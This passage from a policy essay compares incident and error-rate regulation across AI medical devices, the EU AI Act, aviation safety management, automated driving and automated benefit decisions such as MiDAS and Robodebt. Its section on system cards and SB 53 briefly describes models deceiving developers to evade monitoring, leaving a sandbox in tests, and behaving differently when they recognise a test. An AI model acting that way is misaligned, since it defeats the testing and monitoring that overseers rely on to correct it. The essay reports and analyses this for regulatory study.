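Recalls are better evidence than raw reports, because somebody has decided that the product needed correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices that reached the market by the same route, known as 510(k). That route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but it doesn't require a test on patients.

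*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the 505 devices for which the FDA's documents reported a clinical performance study, and 7.8% of the 218 devices with no such study.

Lee and colleagues also found higher odds of recall for devices without reported validation, but this does not by itself show that testing prevents recalls, because the devices differ in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. After they adjusted for such differences, the link between clinical studies and recalls was much less certain. A recall of an AI device may also be unrelated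 to its AI.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching incident report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the 18 European countries the researchers searched. The researchers may have missed some matches because product names vary between databases. Still, the manufacturers of about half the recalled devices seem to have learned of the problem in some other way, perhaps from their own tests or from complaints that never became official reports.

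### Changing a model without asking again

Manufacturers normally need a new FDA clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrains its model every few months would have to keep applying. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In guidance finalised two years later, the FDA asks developers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will carry out and test each one, and the risks involved.

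A plan for the scan reader might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. It could require each new version to miss no more than 6% of cancers in a fixed test and to do no worse than before on any brand. A version could then go to hospitals without another application only if it passes and does nothing outside the plan, such as looking for a different disease. This partly answers Koopman's complaint about pooling miles across software releases, because each version has to pass the test on its own. But a fixed test can't detect changes in the patients.

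In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, which measures and data sources work, and what sort of decline should trigger a response. The request set no new requirements. Babic and colleagues had suggested quarterly updates from manufacturers whenever the training data or the conditions of use changed substantially, along with checks on different groups of patients.

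FDA staff would have to read these updates. According to Reuters, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the FDA unit that assesses imaging software left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

### What AI law borrowed

The EU's AI Act applies much the same design to what it calls high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 72 requires the companies that provide these systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout each system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report any serious incident, including a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same 15-day, 10-day and two-day limits as the device regulation.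 AI medical devices already fall under that regulation, so under the Act their makers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

Serious-incident reports under the AI Act are meant partly to help authorities spot "potentially harmful patterns" early, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). However, the Act does not include the statistical trigger for trend reports found in Article 88 of the medical device regulation. If a hiring model's error rate doubled without a serious incident, the provider's monitoring ought to reveal it, and the provider might have to correct the model, but it would not automatically have to file a trend report.

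Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, have applied since 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems start later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, duties not specifically mentioned in the amendments keep their old dates, and these would include the duties in Articles 72 and 73.

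But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system. Until those rules apply, Articles 72 and 73 probably cannot bind anyone in practice. The new law also dropped a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents include a developer losing control of a model, resulting in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline.

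| Rules | What one event triggers | What a rising rate triggers |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A report within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | No routine trend report, but the FDA can order a study |
| EU medical devices | A report within 15, 10 or 2 days | A trend report if the increase is significant and could upset the balance of benefit and risk |
| EU AI Act | A report within 15, 10 or 2 days | No trend report |
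| California SB 53 | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No trend report |
| New York RAISE Act | A report within 72 hours | No trend report |

The states had a good reason to start with single incidents. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their rate from experience, and the first one may reveal a danger that no test had found, so it would make no sense to wait for a statistically significant increase. That reasoning is much weaker for common, smaller failures, which state incident reports will not include.

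### Misbehaviour as a percentage

Laboratories publish rates for some kinds of misbehaviour in system cards, the reports they release with new models to describe how the models behaved in tests. In an invented example, a laboratory gives three successive models the same 1,000 tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It reports that the first model used files from outside the sandbox in 40% of the tasks, the second in 3.5% and the third in 3.2%.

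The fall from 40% is a large improvement. The gap between 3.5% and 3.2% amounts to three tasks and could easily be due to chance.

None of these test results would by itself count as a critical safety incident in California, because SB 53's provision on deception explicitly excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer must report a single sufficiently dangerous deception in real use, but need not file an incident report for a model that misbehaves in 40% of tests. The exclusion is reasonable because developers should not have to fear the consequences of testing hard, but it leaves them to decide what percentage is too high.

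The percentages also depend on the tasks the laboratory chose, so 3.2% is not how often the model would do the same thing in ordinary work. A model that recognised the test might behave differently in real use. A European device maker has to keep counting incidents after release, and must already have written down how often it expects them and how it will detect an increase.

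## Safety management in aviation and automated driving

Airlines also count incidents and set alarms for increases, but they have to look for hazards before the count rises. A safety management system is an organisation's documented routine for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the reductions work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, requires airlines, aircraft manufacturers, repair companies, air traffic services and major airports to have one. The requirements are in Annex 19 to the treaty on international flying. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the latest version, scheduled to apply from 26 November 2026. A state that doesn't comply has to notify ICAO of the difference.

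### One hazard in four parts

Suppose an airline flies to an airport with a short runway, and its pilots sometimes touch down too far along it. On a wet day, a long landing could end in a runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway. Annex 19 divides safety management into policy, risk management, assurance and promotion, and the airline needs all four to deal with long landings.

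An airline writes its safety policy before anyone has noticed a particular problem. It names an executive who remains accountable for safety even when others do the work. The policy has to state which behaviour the airline will not tolerate and when it will not discipline anyone, so a pilot who lands too far down the runway knows whether it is safe to report it. It also has to state which managers may accept which risks. Otherwise, a manager responsible for ticket sales might also decide that a short runway is long enough to use.

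Risk management starts with finding the hazard. Annex 19 requires the airline to look for hazards proactively as well as learn from excursions after they happen. Analysts might read the flight data from ordinary landings and find that 3% of landings at this airport touch down too far along the runway, compared with 1% elsewhere. They estimate how likely an excursion is and how bad it would be. The airline then instructs pilots to abandon any landing that will miss the touchdown zone, and stops landing there with a tailwind when the runway is wet.

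Assurance means checking whether these measures worked, for example by tracking whether the 3% falls. The airline must also look for changes that could alter the risk, such as a heavier aircraft or repairs that shorten the runway. A robotaxi company with the same duty would have to assess how a software update might change its cars' behaviour around school buses before releasing the update.

Promotion covers training and communication. The airline has to explain why it introduced the new rule, since pilots who think an abandoned landing will count against them may land anyway.

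Nobody in this example was injured or careless, so a court would have had no case to hear.

### When a rate sets off an alarm

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) uses runway excursions to show how a safety indicator works. An invented organisation has 100 excursions per million aircraft movements in 2018 and wants to halve that rate by 2022. It sets targets of fewer than 78 for 2019 and fewer than 64 for 2020. It meets the 2019 target but misses the 2020 one and exceeds its alert level in two consecutive periods, so its managers have to decide what to do.

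The organisation chooses its targets, but it calculates alert levels from its own recent record. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3, and each rate differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate usually varies, is 0.5. The three alert levels for the next year are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, or 3.5, 4 and 4.5.

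Four years are too few to measure normal variation well. If the rates are accidents per million departures and the organisation has 2 million departures a year, it had 7, 5, 7 and 5 accidents, an average of six. The square-root rule gives a typical chance variation of about 2.4 accidents for a count of six, or 1.2 per million departures, more than twice the 0.5 in the calculation. An organisation whose true rate never changed would reach the top alert level, at nine accidents, about one year in seven. With 200 million departures a year, the typical chance variation would be only about 0.12 per million, and reaching the top level would be strong evidence that something had changed.

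Under this method, a steady decline in safety also raises the alert levels. Suppose the rate over four years is 3, 3.5, 4 and then 4.5. The alert levels for the fifth year are about 4.3, 4.9 and 5.4, so a rate of 5 sets off the middle alert. If the rate keeps rising by 0.5 a year and the organisation keeps using the latest four years to set the levels, the middle alert will go off every year and the top one never will, even after the rate has tripled. Fixed targets are a useful check on this.

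ICAO warns that alert levels work best for purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as engines, and less well where people are involved. It does not require them for every indicator. The 2025 amendment also removed the closest thing Annex 19 had to a national error rate, the "acceptable level of safety performance" that each state was supposed to set for its whole aviation system. States had found this level hard to set, so ICAO replaced it with more basic duties to measure and manage safety.

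### One in a billion

American and European rules require aircraft designers to ensure that a catastrophic failure, typically one that would kill most or all of the people on board, is "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as about one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived the figure from airliners' past accident rate. Airliners used to have roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. Regulators took that rate as the total allowance, assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

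No manufacturer can measure a failure rate as low as one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, it would need 3 billion hours without the failure to be 95% confident of meeting that target. The world's airlines together fly roughly 75 million hours a year, so this would take about 40 years, and the aircraft would have to be in service the whole time.

Engineers argue from the design instead. Suppose a flight-control computer fails once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft has two, either of which can fly it. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, comfortably within the target. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the aircraft will lose both about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. So the engineers have to look for shared causes, and the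 rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

Software doesn't wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that no practical amount of testing could show that software was reliable enough to meet such a target. Regulators therefore look at how rigorously developers specified, wrote and checked the code. That rigour is hard to show for a learned model, because developers can't trace its millions of parameters to written requirements. Adding a second copy of the model doesn't help either, because two identical models reading the same scan will miss the same tumours.

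### Investigating one accident at a time

Even when an airline has a low accident rate, states must investigate every accident, as well as serious incidents involving all but the smallest aircraft. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of these investigations is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability.

In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while their automatic collision-avoidance system was telling them to climb. The other crew also descended, following their own system's instruction. German investigators found that the controller had been working alone at two screens while technicians had parts of the equipment switched off, and that the rules on which instruction to follow were unclear. ICAO then clarified that pilots should follow the automatic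 system.

A single collision led every airline to change its practice. The change should have come 17 months earlier, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after the same kind of conflict, injuring about 100 people. Neither event would have changed a worldwide accident rate much.

Aviation News Online's *ICAO tightens accident investigation rules to boost transparency and independence* reports that new standards will reinforce investigators' right to unrestricted access to evidence without delay, but only from November 2028.

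### Protected reports and their limits

Near misses are harder to investigate than crashes, because often only the crew knows about them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. They told their airline, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system open to pilots from every American airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

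Under what the aviation industry calls just culture, people should be punished for recklessness but not for honest mistakes made in line with their training. Under Annex 19, states must stop anyone from using voluntary safety reports in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against employees or their organisations. ICAO recommends the same protection for mandatory reports.

An authority can lift the protection in three cases. The first is when the facts reasonably suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. The other two are when justice or safety requires the report's release, and in both the authority must decide that the benefits outweigh the harm to future reporting. The protection should cover a pilot who admits to landing long because of a misread wind report, but not one who admits to landing drunk.

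A no-blame investigation doesn't prevent lawsuits or prosecutions either. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline on an international flight is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to roughly $200,000. Above that, it is liable unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's report on an accident in an American damages suit, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. In a criminal case in 2007, a Swiss court found four employees of the company that ran air traffic control at Überlingen guilty of negligent homicide.

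Because of this separation, a victim's family may know that a damning report exists and be unable to use it. In return, investigators hear about hazards that they would otherwise learn about only after a crash. This trade-off makes less sense for a machine's own records, because fear of blame doesn't stop a car's computer from recording a near miss. The people who need protection are the engineers who doubt a software release and the remote assistants who give a car the wrong answer.

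### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have prevented this, but Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

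Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, attribute the failure to business pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that MCAS had already worked on a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about. The tanker's good record was used in place of an analysis of the airliner, much as a company might cite miles driven with its old software as evidence that its new software is safe.

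After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Although it had this alarming rate and the first results of an investigation into a single crash, it issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Defenders of safety management can fairly answer that, at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, American rules required a safety management system from airlines but not from manufacturers such as Boeing. Boeing adopted one voluntarily after the crashes, so its later record is the better test of whether such systems work.

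Congress ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel's February 2024 report made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had written the necessary procedures, but they were complicated and kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their part in them. Some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, partly because managers who influenced their pay could also investigate their reports.

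In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it. The NTSB criticised Boeing's safety management system for failing to identify and reduce the risk, and the FAA for not overseeing that system properly. In April 2024, the FAA required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems within three years.

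Critics blame the paperwork itself. Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a firm produces safety management documents without reducing any risk. Defenders blame poor implementation and weak supervision. The panel's findings support both views, since the procedures themselves confused employees, and employees feared retaliation even though the procedures were supposed to prevent that fear. At the least, a regulator can't treat the existence of a safety management system as evidence that it works.

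Boeing also faced criminal liability. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, but they then made a new one with the company, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

### Do these systems reduce accidents?

Evidence on whether safety management systems work is limited. In a 2012 review for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, Matthew Thomas found few studies that tested these systems against objective results, and few of those concerned transport. Well-implemented systems were associated with better safety, but it was unclear which parts mattered. Robson and colleagues, who reviewed workplace systems in *Safety Science* in 2007, found mostly favourable results but thought the studies too weak to support a recommendation.

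Better studies would be hard to do because crashes are rare. An airline with 500,000 flights a year and one fatal accident per 5 million flights would have one every ten years. Even if a new system halved that rate, nobody could tell from the airline's record for decades. Researchers can count long landings instead, but they have to assume that fewer long landings mean fewer crashes. Flying has become far safer over the past half-century, but engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same period, so the gain can't all be due to safety management.

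### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum approved the same requirements under two treaties, one from 1958 and one from 1998, and expected them to take effect in January 2027. Under the 1958 treaty, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such mutual recognition.

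The rules borrow much from aviation. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, monitor its cars in use and fit them with equipment that records safety data. It must also report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, which describes the January draft. It must first present a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

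The forum chose not to define that driver with a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft had no single performance measure. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explains that the draft relied less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. Under the proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, and no approach counts as better than another.

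This avoids fixing an arbitrary threshold in law, but it gives the manufacturer a lot of control. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that under UL 4600, an American standard that also uses safety cases, whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means. One company could compare crash rates while another reconstructed individual crashes, as Waymo did in Santa Monica, and each might choose the method that made its cars look safer. Much therefore depends on the reviewer. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer could take its case to whichever national authority it expected to be easiest to satisfy, and the other countries would have to accept the result.

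A safety case can cover hazards that crash counts miss. Koopman and Widen cite 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. Nobody could show that any of these incidents had hurt someone, so they would hardly affect a crash rate, but a company required to look for hazards would have to address them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the FIA, the world federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

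### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall because of them. Koopman and Widen similarly want both a careful-driver standard and a positive risk balance, but the Act applies its standard to the vehicle's general level of safety, not to each crash.

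The Act also separates different kinds of accountability. The government authorises vehicles and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Special inspectors investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without trying to establish blame. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drove itself. The company behind the car commits a crime if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. Cruise might have broken such a law when it left out of its early reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In 2025 the government aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

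The United States voted for the UN rules under the 1998 treaty, but the vote did not make them American law. According to a January 2026 Federal Register notice, each country is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of them. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without government approval before sale. Those standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and seat belts, and NHTSA has examined 81 of them to see how they could apply to automated vehicles. NHTSA has also sought to renew its crash-reporting rules for three years with lighter requirements.

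NHTSA can act once a pattern appears, but a company does not need the agency to approve its hazard analysis before its cars start carrying passengers.

### Which parts AI can borrow

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating mistakes seen in past disasters, such as rushing, discouraging people from reporting bad news and blaming the last person in the chain. They also object to treating a model's test scores as proof of safety, because components that all work correctly can still combine into a dangerous system. For example, the safety of an AI scan reader with a 6% miss rate may depend on whether the radiologist using it still double-checks its readings.

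A few companies build the leading AI models, about as few as build large airliners, but many thousands of hospitals, employers and insurers decide how to use them, which makes aviation's supervision harder to copy. Unlike an airline, a firm that sorts job applications usually doesn't need a certificate to operate.

Aviation also has common categories for reporting hazards, and ICAO requires states to share findings that matter to other states. AI incidents may go unreported, and those that are reported go to separate bodies. The American medical-device database has no code for AI. AI errors can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, because a wrongly rejected applicant may never learn that a machine was involved.

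The faster pace of change in automated driving is only partly a problem. An aircraft design can fly for decades with few major alterations, while a robotaxi company may replace its software several times a year. But the company can test each new version on thousands of recorded situations before releasing it, which no airline can do with a newly trained pilot. Investigators can also rerun the model, but they may still be unable to explain why it responded as it did, and few people have the training to try.

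Whether investigators can examine every failure depends on how many there are. The NTSB investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, mostly involving small planes, so someone could reasonably investigate each of Waymo's 140 or so annual injury crashes. A chatbot with 900 million weekly users gives too many bad answers for anyone to investigate each one, so investigators would have to choose the worst cases and a random sample of the rest.

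The software industry already has one way to attach consequences to an error rate. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping large online services running, in which managers agree in advance on an "error budget". If a service may be down 0.1% of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, engineers can delay new features until it is stable again. Senior managers can overrule them, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and leads to a review. An AI company could set a budget for harmful errors in the same way.

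Such a budget works for a website because a few minutes offline is tolerable and managers already want to avoid it. A company may care less about errors that harm only strangers, in which case a regulator would have to set and enforce the budget. No budget could sensibly allow even one failure that could kill hundreds of people at once. Developers would have to argue from the design, before release, that the system is safe, as aircraft makers do, but they don't yet have a good way to make that argument for learned models.

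## Automated decisions about people

A website can have an error budget because no customer has a claim to any particular minute of service. But a laid-off worker who qualifies for unemployment benefit is entitled to it, however few mistakes the agency made that month. Someone wrongly accused of fraud also has a claim to a correct decision, whatever the overall error rate. So does someone whose post a platform removes although it broke no rule, but that claim has weaker legal backing.

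### Appeals and audits

A person affected by an automated decision can appeal, which makes somebody reconsider that one decision. An agency can also audit the whole system by checking a sample of decisions or the rule behind them, even if no one has complained.

Suppose an agency stops paying 10,000 people and is wrong about 2,000 of them. 300 of those 2,000 appeal, along with 100 people whose payments were rightly stopped, and every appeal is decided correctly. The agency has lost 75% of its appeals and reversed 3% of its decisions. Neither percentage measures its true error rate, which is 20%, and 1,700 people are still wrongly going without payments. An auditor who draws 400 of the 10,000 files at random should find about 80 mistakes, and could then estimate that the error rate is between roughly 16% and 24%. If the mistakes share a cause, the agency can correct its rule, but the people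 it has already wrongly cut off won't be paid unless somebody reopens their files.

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, cite a 1965 study of several hundred people denied welfare, only two of whom knew enough about the hearing process to use it. People who do appeal tend to have understood the denial letter, found help or had an unusually strong case. Courts have a similar problem with default judgments, which they enter against people who never respond to a lawsuit. Marcus and colleagues report that in one court that already checked the paperwork, more than 10% of default judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or substantially reduced the sum. Another 30% had faults serious enough to require a new or amended filing.

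### Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge began receiving federal disability benefits in 1968. Four years later, according to the judgment on FindLaw, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and decided he had recovered. He could get a hearing before a judge only after the payments stopped, and a decision would take more than a year. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first, a right welfare recipients had held since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

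In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. It weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and anyone who won later would receive back pay. Decisions rested mostly on doctors' written reports, so the Court thought a hearing before benefits ended would add little. Hearings for everyone would cost money that might otherwise go to other deserving claimants.

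The test resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it applies to a procedure instead of a single act. The Court held that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape the rules. Justice Brennan's dissent described the situation of Eldridge himself, who had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and was sleeping in one bed with his wife and their children.

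The parties also disagreed about the error rate. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of the decisions that people took to a hearing were reversed. The government put the rate at 3.3% by counting those reversals as a share of all terminations, including the many that never reached a hearing. Both figures can be right if about one termination in 18 went to a hearing. The Court distrusted such statistics, partly because claimants could add new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been careless. That objection is fair, but nobody had measured the risk of error that the Court had to weigh.

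### Quality control for judges

In 1974 the law professor Jerry Mashaw argued that hearings could not make a benefits system accurate, because most claimants lacked the knowledge and skill to contest a case. He wanted agencies, rather than claimants, to be responsible for finding mistakes. Agencies would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, continually check samples of decisions, and respond to recurring errors with training or more staff.

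Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, considered how much greater accuracy in disability decisions was worth. The average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy would be worth $300 a claim and justify spending 60% more on administration. But Mashaw distrusted this calculation because when an agency wrongly denies a claim, the $30,000 stays with taxpayers. The real loss is the extra good the money would have done the claimant, which is large for someone severely disabled and small for someone on the borderline, where two careful judges might disagree. He therefore thought it sensible to concentrate on clear errors.

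He also explained why managing the totals can conflict with individual rights. If every judge had to approve between 30% and 40% of claims, the large differences between judges would nearly disappear. But claimants would then compete with one another for a benefit that the law promises each of them on the facts of their own case.

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, provided an unusually good test of Mashaw's idea. It picked 5% of its draft decisions at random for an extra review by a select group of attorneys. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, used records of more than 500,000 cases to compare the reviewed decisions with the rest. Ames had once run the review office. Veterans appealed the two groups of decisions at about the same rate, and the court above the Board sent them back at about the same rate.

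Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from Stanford's SIEPR, reports that the court returned nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions in which reviewers had found no error. This doesn't by itself disprove the Board's figure. If, say, veterans appealed 6% of decisions and the court returned 75% of those, it would return only 4.5% of all decisions. The random comparison is much harder to explain away. The Board also measured its own accuracy using a lenient definition of error, and the result could affect its funding.

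Curda (2023, *VA Disability Benefits*) told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims had returned about 80% of the Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions it reviewed over three years, often because the Board had not explained them adequately. The Board's own reviewers counted only "undebatable" errors, and its judges could ignore their corrections. The Board had also lost so much data that auditors could not verify its accuracy rate for two of four years.

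The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council sorted the errors it found into about 170 types and trained judges on the ones they made. When nearly every judge misapplied a policy, the Council took this as a sign that the policy was unclear. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) reports that the share of cases the Council sent back to judges fell from 21.8% in 2010 to 14.3% in 2014. Among judges with unusually high caseloads and approval rates, the agency's inspector general found quality problems in 66% of cases in 2010 and 28% in 2013.

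Ray helped run the programme, and the Council could have lowered its own figure by becoming more lenient. The federal courts provide an outside check. Their returns fell from 49.5% of new cases in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013, then rose to 47.4% in 2014. The programme probably helped, though nobody tested it as rigorously as the veterans' programme. The agency has since built software that flags more than 30 kinds of possible error in a draft decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022). Such a tool can check every decision before it reaches the claimant, so the agency can use it to correct individual cases as well as the rule.

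### Michigan's fraud computer

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a computer system called MiDAS decide, with no human check, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent questions to people whose records didn't match, often through online accounts they no longer used. It treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The state could then demand the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collect the total from wages and tax refunds.

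The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database. About 28,000 other fraud findings had involved a person at some stage. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and overturned 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

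In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns $462 to every week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming, whether a computer or a human applies the rule.

Appeals did give warning that the fraud findings were unreliable. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The full review produced a very close result, because when nearly every finding is wrong, it makes little difference which ones are appealed. But the auditor also found that many people could not appeal in time because they had not received proper notice. The backlog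 of all appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a representative of claimants complained of travelling to hearings only to find the case dismissed, which helps the individual claimant but produces no ruling on the software.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped its fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants and a union sued in federal court. Its review of old cases followed pressure from federal officials, including a Michigan congressman. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

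People had to bring a separate class action to be compensated for the other damage, such as lost homes and bankruptcies. A 2019 ruling by the state's supreme court reduced the number who could be paid, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The legislature set aside $20 million, according to MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022), so taxpayers bore the cost. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024.

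The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, though the agency's own error rates imply closer to 34,000. Only about 3,000 belonged to the class action, and they waited nearly nine years for an average share of about $6,700 before legal fees. The audit covered far more people, but only the lawsuit compensated people for more than the money the state had taken.

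### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with a scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015, its welfare department took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who spent half the year on benefits and half in a job therefore appeared to have hidden income. The department asked people to disprove the resulting debts, often with payslips several years old.

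Its error rate depends on what counts as an error. In early 2017 officials acknowledged that about 20% of the people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had explained their circumstances. That figure excluded people who owed something but less than the department claimed, as well as any errors in the debts of people who paid without arguing. Legally, every debt based on averaging alone was invalid, so the error rate for those debts was 100%, even though some of these people had probably been overpaid.

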